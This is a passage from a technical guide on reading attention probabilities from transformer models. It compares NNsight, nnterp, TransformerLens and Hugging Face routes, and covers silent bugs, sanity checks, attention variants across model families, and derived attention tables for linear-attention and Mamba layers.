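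Other internal values may change when researchers move old experiments to the bridge. HookedTransformer rewrote a model's parameters on loading, for example by merging the trained scale of a normalisation step into the next matrix. These rewrites change the numbers in the residual stream but leave the predictions and attention patterns the same, apart from rounding. The bridge keeps the original parameters unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. At release, the bridge lacked HookedTransformer's options for spreading a model over several GPUs.

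### NNsight and nnterp

NNsight (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2025) also works on the original Hugging Face code. Users write ordinary PyTorch instructions inside a block that begins with `with model.trace(...)`. NNsight runs them during the model's own computation and keeps the values marked with `.save()`. The same code can run on NDIF, a shared service that hosts large models, so a researcher can study Llama 3.1 405B without owning the hardware for it.

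An ordinary PyTorch hook can read only what enters or leaves a module, such as a layer's attention part. In most models, the attention probabilities are a temporary variable inside that module. NNsight's `source` feature reaches them by giving every operation in the module's code a name that it derives from the code itself. The path for GPT-J, an older open-weight model, appears in nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model*:

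```python
model.attentions[0].source.self__attn_0.source.self_attn_dropout_0.output
```

The path leads to the first call of `self._attn` in the attention part of layer 0, and within that function to the first call of `self.attn_dropout`. It stops working if Hugging Face renames either of them. If someone adds another call to `self.attn_dropout` earlier in the function, the path still works but leads to a different value.

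nnterp, Dumas's library, builds on NNsight and stores such paths for the architectures it supports, so most users never have to write one:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

prompt = "The cat sat on the mat"
lm = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)
with lm.trace(prompt):
    pattern = lm.attention_probabilities[5].save()
```

The option also switches the model to eager attention. Dumas warns that access to the probabilities depends heavily on Hugging Face's implementation and may break with new releases of Transformers. After an update, the quickest way to see what nnterp reads is to have it print the code around the stored path.

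### Comparing the routes

| Route | Exactness | Coverage | Speed and memory | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `output_attentions` | The values from the model's eager code | Most models in Transformers with softmax attention | Eager speed; keeps the patterns of all layers | A backend that returns no patterns; a model class that fails to pass them on |
| Custom function | Exact if the user's formula matches the model's | Models that use AttentionInterface | Near the speed of a fused kernel if it computes few rows | A missing mask function; special terms in the softmax |
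| HookedTransformer | A reimplementation that may differ from the original | About two dozen families when version 2.0 came out | Plain attention; can keep selected layers | New architectures; planned removal |
| TransformerBridge | The original model, though the bridge computes some patterns itself | 48 architectures in version 3.0 | Plain attention; can keep selected layers | Errors in an adapter; changes in Transformers |
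| NNsight with nnterp | The variable inside the model's eager code | Over 50 model variants, with gaps for attention probabilities | Eager speed; can keep selected layers | Renamed functions or variables in Transformers |

Memory often determines the choice of method, because `output_attentions` keeps the patterns of every layer until the run ends. With a hook or a trace, the user can save one layer, or one head of it, and discard the rest. TransformerLens's `run_with_cache` stores all activations by default, so for long texts it is better to use `run_with_hooks` with a function that keeps only the required part.

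Dumas cites measurements by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues in which NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory. The measurements predate TransformerBridge, so they apply only to HookedTransformer. For reading attention probabilities, the choice of library probably matters less than the need for plain attention, which every option except the custom function requires.

For a short text and a common model, `output_attentions` is enough, and its results are easy for others to reproduce. TransformerLens and nnterp are more convenient for comparing several models or for experiments that also change the patterns. A custom function takes the most care, but it is the only one of these methods that suits very long texts.

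### Errors that raise no error message

A Llama 2 user once asked for the attention patterns of the prompt "Cats chase dogs", which the tokenizer splits into six tokens. The first row for head 0 in layer 0 was:

0.3464, 0.1967, 0.0438, 0.1245, 0.0281, 0.2606

In a causal model like Llama 2, this row should have been 1 followed by five zeros. Instead, 65 percent of the attention went to later tokens. The other rows had the same fault, yet every row summed to 1 up to rounding.

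A bug in Transformers, fixed in 2024, would produce this result. PyTorch's fused function can apply a causal mask itself, so Transformers didn't build one when all texts in a batch had the same length. When a user asked for attention patterns, Llama's SDPA class switched to the eager computation, which needs an explicit mask, but Transformers hadn't built one. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* fixed this for Llama and JetMoE, and for Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo, whose code had copied Llama's logic. The Llama 2 user had supplied a single prompt without choosing a backend, which fits the conditions for the bug. The user didn't mention the version of Transformers, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

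The model ran without a mask in such cases, so both its predictions and its attention patterns were wrong. A researcher who compared an ordinary run with one that returned attention would have compared two different computations.

Another change affected code that reads the output of whole layers. Since version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models return a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple that contains one. Older scripts use `output[0]` to get the tensor out of the tuple, but on a tensor `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch. If the script then uses `[:, -1]` to pick the last token's vector, it gets the last number of every token's vector instead. Python raises no error because both expressions are valid. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's tests detected it on the first day.

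In version 5, CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, stopped returning its attention probabilities. According to Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, the new code in both the vision and text parts left them out of the result, so users received `None`. The release notes for 5.1.0, *New Model additions*, list the fix. A fused backend would also be expected to give `None`, so an affected user could easily have blamed the backend and switched to eager attention without success.

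More such changes are likely. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* list 1,200 commits since the previous minor release. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three further releases between 26 and 29 October 2026, one of which only fixed a bug that had stopped vLLM from loading some models. Researchers who publish attention patterns should therefore record the exact versions of Transformers and of any library built on it.

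### A checklist

According to its documentation, nnterp checks the row sums when it loads a model, along with whether the array has the expected shape and whether changing the probabilities changes the model's next-token scores. The test function checks layer 0 unless the user names another layer, and with `use_trace=False` it checks only the shape. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain. The Llama 2 pattern above would have passed all three tests, because none of them checks for attention to later tokens.

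The first three checks below take a few lines for a single text of `n` tokens without padding:

```python
a = outputs.attentions[5].float()
assert a.shape == (1, model.config.num_attention_heads, n, n)
assert (a.sum(-1) - 1).abs().max() < 0.01      # rows sum to 1
assert a.triu(1).max() == 0                    # nothing above the diagonal
```

1. Compare the shape with the model's configuration. The second dimension should equal the number of query heads, which can be larger than the number of key heads. During generation with a cache, only the pass over the prompt gives a square table.

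2. Add up each row, after converting the numbers to 32 bits. Rounding to bfloat16 can change an entry by up to 0.4 percent, so a row may miss 1 by the same amount. Larger gaps point to the wrong variable, to dropout or to a model with a modified softmax, such as gpt-oss.

3. In a left-to-right model, confirm that every entry above the diagonal is 0 and that the first row is 1 followed by zeros. This check doesn't apply to encoders such as BERT, or to a causal model that the user has switched to attend in both directions.

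4. If the batch contains padding, check that real tokens give it no attention. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* explains that Transformers doesn't create a padding mask by itself, because some models have no padding token and some users want the model to attend to it. The tokenizer normally supplies the mask, so the problem arises when someone passes only the token numbers to the model. Ignore the rows of the padding tokens themselves. If the padding is on the left, the first token of the text isn't in the first column.

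5. Make sure that dropout is off. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training and enlarges the others to compensate, and nnterp usually reads the probabilities after this step. With a dropout rate of 10 percent, the row 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 could become 0.739, 0, 0.100, which sums to 0.839. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off, and two runs on the same text should then give the same pattern.

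6. Recompute a few rows from the queries and keys, using the model's own scaling and mask. Then multiply the pattern by the values and the output matrix and compare the result with what the attention part adds to the residual stream. This second comparison is stricter, because it also fails if the pattern belongs to another layer or another head. Running the test in 32-bit precision makes it easier to tell real errors from rounding. It is also worth comparing the model's predictions under eager attention and SDPA. Hugging Face added such a test along with the Llama fix, and it would have exposed the missing mask.

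7. Change the pattern during a run and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the software is probably reading a copy that the model never uses. The arrays from `output_attentions` can't pass this test, because the model has finished with them by the time the user receives them. The edit itself needs some care. The example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets all attention to the first token to zero and divides each row by its new sum. In a causal model, the first row contains nothing else, so the division is 0 by 0 and gives NaN. Later layers spread the NaN to every position, and a test that asks only whether the output changed would count this as a success. Leaving the first row unedited avoids the problem, and the test should also confirm that the new output contains ordinary numbers.

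## Which model families expose attention probabilities, and does the matrix mean the same thing in each?

The checks above assume the original transformer's attention formula, but most current models depart from it. LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* catalogues 101 model designs, of which 65 use grouped-query attention or a close variant, in which several heads share keys and values. Other designs set most of the attention matrix to zero regardless of the input, and in gpt-oss the rows don't sum to 1.

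New variants appear every few weeks. Between 30 September and 16 October, LLM Architecture Gallery (2026) added models including Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, which has four layers that attend to only part of the text for every layer that attends to all of it, and StepFun's Step-5 Preview, which mixes in sparse attention.

### Support by family

The nnterp column follows Dumas's revised paper of 14 December 2025. The TransformerLens column follows that library's *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* (as of 29 May 2026) and *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* (as of 19 June 2026). In that column, "Yes" means the family has an adapter and the library's component for its type of attention has hooks inside the attention computation. "Adapter only" means the model loads, but the documentation doesn't confirm a hook on the attention pattern.

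| Family | Attention variant | nnterp | TransformerLens | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard; trained position vectors | Yes | Yes | None; the standard formula applies |
| Llama | Rotary positions; grouped-query in the larger Llama 2 models and in all of Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | Fewer key heads than query heads in the grouped-query models |
| Qwen2, Qwen3 | Grouped-query, rotary; Qwen3 normalises queries and keys | Yes, but Qwen2-MoE unfinished | Yes, but no Qwen2-MoE adapter | Scores in Qwen2 and Qwen3 have different ranges |
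| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | As Qwen3, plus an output gate | Not listed | Preliminary | Only some layers have a pattern |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | Grouped-query, rotary, sliding windows; soft-capping in Gemma 2 | Yes | Yes | Most zeros come from the window |
| OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | Rotary, normalised queries and keys; sliding windows in OLMo 3 | Not listed | Yes | Windows in some layers of OLMo 3 |
| Mistral, Mixtral | Grouped-query, rotary; sliding window in some releases | Yes | Yes | The configuration gives the window |
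| DeepSeek V3, R1 | Multi-head latent attention | Not listed | Yes | No ordinary key and value matrices |
| gpt-oss | Grouped-query, rotary, sliding windows, learned sink | Unfinished | Adapter only | Rows sum to less than 1 |
| BERT | No causal mask; trained position vectors | Not yet | Adapter only | Tokens attend in both directions |
| T5 | Encoder, decoder and cross-attention | Not yet | Adapter only | Three types of table |
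| Gemma 3 with images, LLaVA | A vision encoder feeding a language model | Gemma 3 only | Text part | Columns can stand for parts of an image |

A model with a blank in either column may still expose its attention probabilities, since most softmax models in Transformers, including BERT and T5, return them when `output_attentions` is enabled with eager attention.

Dumas gives nnterp's coverage as 16 architecture families in the abstract and 21 in the section on validation, while the appendix lists 26 model classes, some of them from the same family. The list of classes is the most useful to a researcher because it marks attention probabilities as unfinished for DBRX, gpt-oss, Qwen2-MoE and StableLM.

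nnterp, which Dumas introduces in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, had reached version 1.3.0 by October 2026. Its package page doesn't list models, so the status of the four classes in that version is uncertain. Loading a model from one of these classes with `enable_attention_probs=True` runs the tests and shows the class's status in the installed version. TransformerLens had adapters for StableLM and gpt-oss in May 2026, but none for DBRX or Qwen2-MoE.

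"Supported by TransformerLens" can refer to HookedTransformer or TransformerBridge, which each have their own set of models, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Even if a model has a bridge adapter, the adapter may not expose the values inside attention. For OpenELM, an Apple model whose number of heads varies by layer, the bridge has hooks on the input and output of attention, but none on the separate queries, keys and values.

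TransformerLens's support for a model can change within weeks. Its Qwen3.5 adapter, as described on 29 May, accepted only the text part of the model and rejected the full version, which also handles images. By 19 June, the library had added components for the vision encoder.

### Shared keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Grouped-query attention keeps a separate query matrix for each head but shares one key matrix and one value matrix across a group of heads, which shrinks the cache of keys and values during generation. Llama 3.2 1B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. Multi-query attention has a single key-value head per layer, as in GPTBigCode, a variant of GPT-2.

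The model still computes one attention pattern per query head, so a layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 32 patterns. Two heads in the same group can attend to different tokens because their queries differ. Even when they read the same value vector, they can write different information to the residual stream, because each query head has its own slice of the output matrix.

The sharing therefore doesn't change how to read a pattern, but it matters in experiments. Replacing one key changes the patterns of all four heads in the group, while replacing one head's pattern changes only that head.

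Sharing key heads among query heads also makes it easy to select the wrong parameters. TransformerLens returns `W_K` with one entry per key-value head. In Llama 3.2 1B, each key head serves four query heads, so query head 5 uses key head 1. `W_K[5]` returns the matrix for query heads 20 to 23, and Python raises no error.

### How position enters the scores

GPT-2 and BERT add a trained position vector to each token's embedding. The residual stream then contains position information, so queries, keys and values can all depend on it.

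Most newer models use rotary position encoding instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose that the rotation is θ per position, and that in one pair the query and the key have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation. Their dot product afterwards is

cos((i − j)θ)

With θ = 1 radian, the result is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. Each pair rotates at its own speed, and the slowest barely rotate across thousands of tokens, so a head can combine a match in content with a preference for certain distances. The value vectors aren't rotated, so distance can affect which tokens a head attends to without changing the information it moves from each one.

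In GPT-2, the query-key circuit is a single matrix that gives the score for any two residual vectors. In a rotary model, the matrix is different for each distance between the two tokens, so an analysis of the parameters has to specify that distance.

Model families apply rotary position embeddings differently. StableLM by default rotates only a quarter of the entries in each head. Gemma 3 has two sets of rotation speeds, one for layers with a sliding window and one for layers that see the whole text. In tests of single components, TransformerLens applies the first set to every layer, including layers 5, 11, 17 and 23, which use the second. The documentation calls this an acceptable tradeoff, but passing a component test is weak evidence that rotation is correct in those four layers. Comparing the whole model's predictions with those of the Hugging Face version would also test rotation there.

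ALiBi, the position scheme in BLOOM and MPT, subtracts a penalty from each attention score and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. The penalty is the distance between the two tokens multiplied by a slope that is fixed for each head. In the three-token example, the tokens are 2, 1 and 0 positions away, so a slope of 0.5 changes their scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A distant token may therefore have a low probability because of the penalty rather than a poor match between query and key.

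Recomputing the scores correctly requires knowing where the model adds the ALiBi penalty. The general ALiBi component in TransformerLens adds it before dividing by √d, so the division shrinks the penalty along with the score. T5 also adds a number to each score, but it learns that number in training for each head and range of distances. It doesn't divide by √d.

### Limits on the scores

Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 normalise each query and key before comparing them. Every vector of d numbers then has length √d, ignoring a trained scale for each entry. The dot product of two such vectors lies between −d and d, and dividing it by √d gives a score between −√d and √d. For d = 128, the range is −11.3 to 11.3, which the trained scales can widen or narrow.

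With normalisation, a key can't get a high score simply because its vector is long. Multiplying the query and key matrices also no longer gives the score, because the normalisation happens between the two.

Some versions of the original OLMo and of OLMoE clip queries and keys to a maximum size. The TransformerLens bridge skips this clipping to avoid a conflict with its hooks. The stated justification is that the usual limit, 100 or more, rarely takes effect.

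Gemma 2 limits the scores themselves through soft-capping:

s′ = c · tanh(s / c)

with c = 50 in the attention layers. Small scores hardly change: a score of 2 becomes 1.999. Scores of 100 and 60 become 48.2 and 41.7, so a gap of 40 shrinks to 6.5, and the token with the lower score receives about one 680th of the other's probability instead of practically nothing. The order of the tokens stays the same and the rows still sum to 1. A researcher who saves Gemma 2's scores should apply a softmax to them and compare the result with the saved pattern. If large scores cause a mismatch, the scores probably come from before the capping.

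### Sliding windows

In a layer with a sliding window of w tokens, each token can attend only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. The mask sets the attention probabilities for all other tokens to zero, just as the causal mask does for future tokens, so these zeros don't depend on the text.

gpt-oss alternates between layers with a window of 128 tokens and layers with full attention, according to NVIDIA. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, as Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a set of lecture slides, shows, so 18 of them have the window. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a windowed layer allows about 3 percent of the links that a full causal layer allows. In Gemma 3, about 85 percent of layers have a window. The first Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, which makes no difference to shorter texts.

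A sliding window changes what counts as a large attention probability. In row 1,000 of a full-attention layer, attention spread evenly would give each token 0.001, so an entry of 0.008 is eight times the even share. In a layer with a 128-token window, the even share is 0.0078, so 0.008 is unremarkable. The window also excludes the first token from every row after the 128th. For those rows, a plot of attention to the first token across the layers of gpt-oss would alternate between nonzero values and zero purely because of the mask.

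As in the chicken example, information can still arrive indirectly. Two layers with 128-token windows can carry it up to 254 positions through an intermediate position, and a single full-attention layer can carry it any distance.

### Latent attention and sparse selection

DeepSeek V3 and R1 use multi-head latent attention. Each layer compresses a token's residual vector x into a shorter latent vector c, and the cache holds this vector instead of separate keys and values for every head. Each head then expands the latent with its own matrices:

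c = xW_D,  k = cW_UK,  v = cW_UV

The model normalises c before the expansion, and each key also has a small rotary part that all heads share. The model compresses queries in a similar way. Each head then computes scores and applies the softmax as usual. The rows of the resulting pattern sum to 1, and an entry of 0.3 means the same as it does in Llama.

Code written for Llama may read attention patterns correctly in DeepSeek models but fail when used to explain those patterns from the model's parameters. These models compute keys by compressing the residual vector, normalising the result and expanding it, so no single key matrix acts on the residual vector. In TransformerLens, `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V` are unavailable for these models, as are the hooks on the separate inputs to queries, keys and values.

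Later DeepSeek models, beginning with V3.2, combine latent attention with sparse attention. For each token that the layer updates:

1. A small additional network, the indexer, gives every earlier token a score of its own.
2. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest indexer scores, up to 2,048 of them.
3. The heads compute attention scores and the softmax for those tokens only.

If the indexer left out token 1 of the three-token example, the head's probabilities for tokens 2 and 3 would be 0.731 and 0.269. Token 1 would have a probability of 0, although its attention score of 2 would have been the highest. That zero comes from the indexer, because the heads never compute a score for a token it leaves out.

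The indexer's zeros depend on the content of the text, whereas a sliding window's zeros are in the same places for every text. A researcher therefore needs the list of selected tokens along with the pattern, and the indexer's scores to explain why a token is missing. Below 2,048 tokens, the layer keeps every token, so the pattern looks like an ordinary model's. In the last row of a 131,072-token text, it keeps 1.6 percent. The adapter that TransformerLens describes is for V3 and R1, which have no indexer.

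### The learned sink in gpt-oss

In gpt-oss, the learned extra term b in each head's softmax acts like the score of one more token:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

This learned sink has no value vector, so the probability assigned to it adds nothing to the output. Ordinary softmax models have no such sink, so their probabilities must sum to 1 over real tokens. MIT HAN Lab describes how these models put unused attention on the first few tokens instead.

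The table shows the three-token example with a sink score of 2.

| Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sink | Sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 without a sink | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 with a sink | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 12, 11, 10 with a sink | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.00003 | 1.000 |

The sink shortens the head's output without changing its direction or the ratios between the tokens' probabilities. In the second row, the head adds 60 percent of what it would have added without a sink. The third row shows a larger departure from the standard formula. Raising all scores by 10 has no effect without a sink, but with one, the general level of the scores determines how much the head contributes, so the row sum is informative. The first row of the pattern is informative too. In other causal models it is always 1 followed by zeros, but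 here the first token's probability would be 0.5 if its score for itself were 2.

This is also relevant to nnterp's unfinished support for gpt-oss. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the array must have as many columns as the text has tokens, and each row must sum to 1. No gpt-oss array can meet both conditions, because keeping the sink's column gives the array one column too many, and dropping it makes the rows sum to less than 1. A correct reading of the model would therefore fail the test.

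Dumas doesn't say why support was held up, but this may be the reason. It can't explain the other three unfinished classes, which use an ordinary softmax. DBRX and Qwen2-MoE are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feedforward networks, but this doesn't change the attention formula. A missing path to the right variable seems more likely in those cases. For gpt-oss, a suitable test would add the sink's probability to the row and check that the total is 1.

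The sink also limits the choice of backend. Hugging Face lists SDPA as unsupported for gpt-oss because the sink has to be included before the softmax. TransformerLens adapters can leave a model's original attention code unwrapped, which is the recommended option for models with attention sinks. This preserves the model's outputs but may leave the attention pattern without a hook.

### Output gates

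Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 let a head reduce its contribution after the softmax. In their softmax layers, the query matrix is twice the usual width. One half produces the query and the other half produces a gate g, which the layer squeezes into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies with the head's result entry by entry:

outputᵢ = (gᵢ ⊙ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The gate depends on the token that the head is updating, not on the tokens it attends to. In a talk on attention sinks, Gu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, groups Qwen3-Next with gpt-oss as models whose design takes sinks into account. For someone reading the pattern, however, the two mechanisms differ. A strong sink shows up as a low row sum. A closed gate leaves the pattern untouched, with rows that sum to 1, even if the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

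The gate can also change which token contributes most. Suppose the value vectors in the three-token example are (0.1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the gate is (0.02, 1). Before gating, the contributions have lengths 0.067, 0.734 and 0.090, so token 2 contributes most. After gating, the lengths are 0.001, 0.015 and 0.090, so token 3 contributes most.

In layers with full attention, TransformerLens has a hook for the gate, `blocks.N.attn.hook_q_gate`. The hook is available only if the user leaves the library's parameter processing off, because that processing removes the gate's half of the query matrix. If any saved values are below 0 or above 1, the hook is reading the gate before it is squeezed into that range. Larson describes version 3.0's support for such hybrid models as rough and preliminary, so the gate is worth checking against the size of the head's actual output. The other layers of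 these models have no softmax, so they have no attention pattern of this kind.

### Encoders, cross-attention and image tokens

BERT has no causal mask, so each row of its attention matrix covers all tokens in the text, and an even split would give each token the same weight in every row.

T5 has separate sets of attention patterns for the encoder, which has no causal mask, the decoder and cross-attention. In cross-attention, each row sums to 1 over the input tokens. The diagonal doesn't show tokens attending to themselves, and no causal mask is needed because the encoder has already processed the whole input. Each column corresponds to a vector from the encoder's last layer, which holds information from many input tokens. A high cross-attention probability between a French word and an English word therefore suggests a translation pair, but the vector at the English position also contains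 information from the word's context.

Vision-language models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3 have two networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projection converts these vectors to the language model's format, and the language model treats them as tokens alongside the text. The encoder's attention probabilities are between patches. The language model's attention probabilities include those from text tokens to image tokens, which a heat map over an image usually shows.

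An image token corresponds less precisely to one part of the input than a word does, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from other patches into its vector. In Gemma 3, the projection also averages neighbouring patches, reducing 4,096 patches to 256 tokens, so each token covers a square of 4 by 4 patches. Any finer detail in a heat map comes from smoothing, not from the model.

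Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions, so a check for zeros above the diagonal will find nonzero entries inside the image block even when the mask is correct. In TransformerLens, the documented components for CLIP and SigLIP, the vision encoders of LLaVA and Gemma 3, have hooks for the input and output of attention but not for the attention pattern.

### Which comparisons between families are sound?

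In every softmax variant described here, the ratio of two probabilities in the same row depends only on the difference between the two final scores:

aᵢⱼ / aᵢₖ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ)

This holds with a sink, because the sink divides both entries by the same larger number, and with a gate, because the gate is applied later. It also holds in windowed and sparse layers, as long as both tokens are available. "This head gives the subject five times as much attention as the object" therefore means the same in GPT-2, Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. However, it only describes how the head weighted the two tokens, not how much the head added to the output.

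Comparing row totals between Llama and gpt-oss takes more care, because a sum over tokens includes Llama's first token but not gpt-oss's sink. Suppose a Llama head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on a name, while a gpt-oss head puts 0.6 on its sink and 0.2 on the same name. The two heads treat the name alike, and removing the first token and the sink before dividing each row by its remaining sum gives the name 0.5 in both. Dividing only the gpt-oss row by its sum over tokens would give the name 0.5 in gpt-oss and leave it at 0.2 in Llama. The correction is approximate because Llama's first token has a value vector and can contribute to the head's output, whereas the sink can't.

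Measures of how widely a head spreads its attention depend on how many tokens it can attend to. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest when every token gets an equal share. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 6.9 for row 1,000 of a full layer and 4.9 for a window of 128. A difference in average entropy between Llama and gpt-oss would therefore partly reflect gpt-oss's window. Comparing only rows within the first 128 tokens, or using only gpt-oss's full layers, removes this effect. The comparison must also treat the first token and the sink the same way in both models.

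Models also split text differently. If a name is one token in one model and three in another, the attention *to* the name in the second model is the sum of its three columns, because probabilities in a row add up. For attention *from* the name, the researcher can average the three rows, since each already sums to 1, or use only the row for the name's last token in both models.

Head numbers don't correspond across models, so a comparison has to match heads by what they do on the same texts. Layer 5, head 3 in GPT-2, for example, has no special relation to layer 5, head 3 in Llama. Counting heads is also harder to interpret in grouped-query models, because the heads within a group share keys. If 8 of 32 heads show a behaviour but come from only two groups, they are weaker evidence of 8 separate mechanisms than 8 heads with their own keys would be. A fair count therefore also reports the number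 of groups.

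## What can be read from layers that have no softmax attention?

Most layers in Qwen3-Next have no softmax and never compute an attention pattern. Like the layers of Mamba, a state-space model, they summarise the text so far in a fixed number of values. Models that combine such layers with softmax attention are called hybrids. From a layer without softmax, a researcher can still derive a table of the weight each token has in the output at each later token, but the entries don't behave like attention probabilities.

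### A state instead of a table

A softmax head keeps the key and value of every token and compares each new query with all the keys. A linear-attention head also has queries, keys and values, but it adds each token's key and value to one matrix, the state, and then discards them:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜ

outputₜ = qₜhₜ

Here kₜvₜ is a matrix that holds the product of every entry of the key with every entry of the value. The decay aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older content fade, and in most recent models the layer computes it from token t. The layer is called "linear attention" because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square.

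With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. At 100,000 tokens, a softmax head would store 25.6 million numbers. But a head can look up values from this fixed-size state without interference only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and 128 dimensions allow at most 128 such keys. PyTorch gives this limited capacity as the reason hybrid models keep some softmax layers.

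In Mamba, the vectors B and C correspond to the key and the query, and a "step size" controls both how strongly a token writes to the state and how much of the old state fades. According to the documentation for a set of Mamba hooks on GitHub, the state has dimensions for batch, channels and state size, but none for tokens. A hook can save the state at any point in the text, but the saved state doesn't show which token wrote which part of it.

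### Deriving the table

Starting from an empty state and applying the update three times gives

h₃ = k₃v₃ + a₃k₂v₂ + a₃a₂k₁v₁

Multiplying by the query q₃ turns this into a weighted sum of the three value vectors. In general, the weight of token s in the output at token t is

(qₜ · kₛ) × aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ

which is the match between query and key, multiplied by all the decays since token s.

Suppose the keys of three tokens are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the third token's query is (2, −0.5), and the decays are a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.5.

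| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query · key | 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Decay since the token | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) derived such tables for Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Researchers already knew that a Mamba layer could run in parallel over the whole text during training and token by token during generation. Ali and colleagues showed that the layer can also be viewed as a form of attention, which lets researchers compare its mechanism with a transformer's. Tri Dao and Albert Gu built this connection into the design of Mamba-2 in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024). *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* explains that the same layer can run either as a recurrence or with an attention-like table. For long texts, software normally uses neither the full table nor a purely token-by-token loop, so a researcher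 who wants the full table has to compute it separately.

### How the derived table differs from an attention pattern

A softmax would turn the products 2, 0.8 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.723, 0.218 and 0.059, so token 3 would hardly matter. In the derived table, token 3 has a weight of −0.5, which is larger in absolute size than token 2's weight. The head subtracts half of token 3's value vector, so a negative entry doesn't mean that the head ignores the token. Whether the subtraction raises or lowers a particular prediction depends on the direction of the value vector.

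The row sums to 0.8, and another row might sum to 3 or to −1. Dividing this row by its sum to make it look like probabilities would give 1.125, 0.5 and −0.625, which can't be read as shares. A heat map is better if it keeps the signs, with one colour for positive entries and another for negative.

The weights also don't have to sum to a fixed total. If token 1 wrote nothing to the state, tokens 2 and 3 would keep their weights of 0.4 and −0.5, whereas masking token 1 before a softmax would raise their probabilities to 0.786 and 0.214.

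The overall size of the weights in a row can also be misleading. In Qwen3-Next, the layer normalises each head's result after the read-out and then applies a gate, so doubling every weight in a row would leave the head's contribution practically unchanged. Only the relative sizes of the weights within the row matter. In gpt-oss, by contrast, a low row sum means a small contribution.

The column labels are also less exact than in a softmax layer. Mamba and Qwen3-Next's linear layers first pass their inputs through a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it. With a convolution of width 4, the column for one token can contain information from the three preceding tokens, in addition to whatever earlier layers have mixed in.

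### When later tokens overwrite earlier ones

The simple update only adds and fades. Suppose a text gives a door code as 417 and later changes it to 925. If both mentions produce the same key, a query for the code returns a blend of the two values. The delta rule addresses this by replacing old content. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 combine it with decay in layers called gated DeltaNet. Modular's *gated_delta*, the documentation of a kernel for Qwen3.5, describes the update for each token, which works as follows:

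1. Multiply the state by the decay.
2. Use the token's key, scaled to length 1, to look up what the state already returns for it.
3. Subtract the result from the token's value, and multiply the difference by a write strength β between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the key by this difference and add the product to the state.
5. Read out the state with the query.

Written as one equation, with I for the identity matrix and kₜkₜᵀ for the key multiplied by itself as a matrix, the update is

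hₜ = aₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)hₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜ

The term in brackets erases what the state held in the direction of the new key. If two tokens have the same key and β is 1 for the second, the first token's weight is 0 from the second token onward.

The effect is harder to predict when keys partly overlap. Setting β to 1 for all three tokens in the example changes the weights from 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 to 0.576, 0.6 and −0.5, so token 2 now has more weight than token 1. Token 1 loses weight because token 2 erases part of its key. Token 2 gains weight because token 3 erases the part of token 2's key that reduced its match with the query.

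An entry in a gated DeltaNet table therefore depends on the keys of all the tokens in between. If token 2 wrote nothing, token 1's weight would return to 0.9. This is a kind of competition that happens when tokens write to the state, before any later query arrives.

Kimi Linear, a hybrid model from Moonshot AI, uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention. It decays each channel separately, according to an abstract by Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz reproduced on OpenTrain. One part of a key can then fade quickly while another lasts, so even without overwriting, the weight is no longer one match multiplied by one decay.

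### What TransformerLens offers

Despite its preliminary support for Mamba and hybrid models, TransformerLens can compute a derived table for two types of layer.

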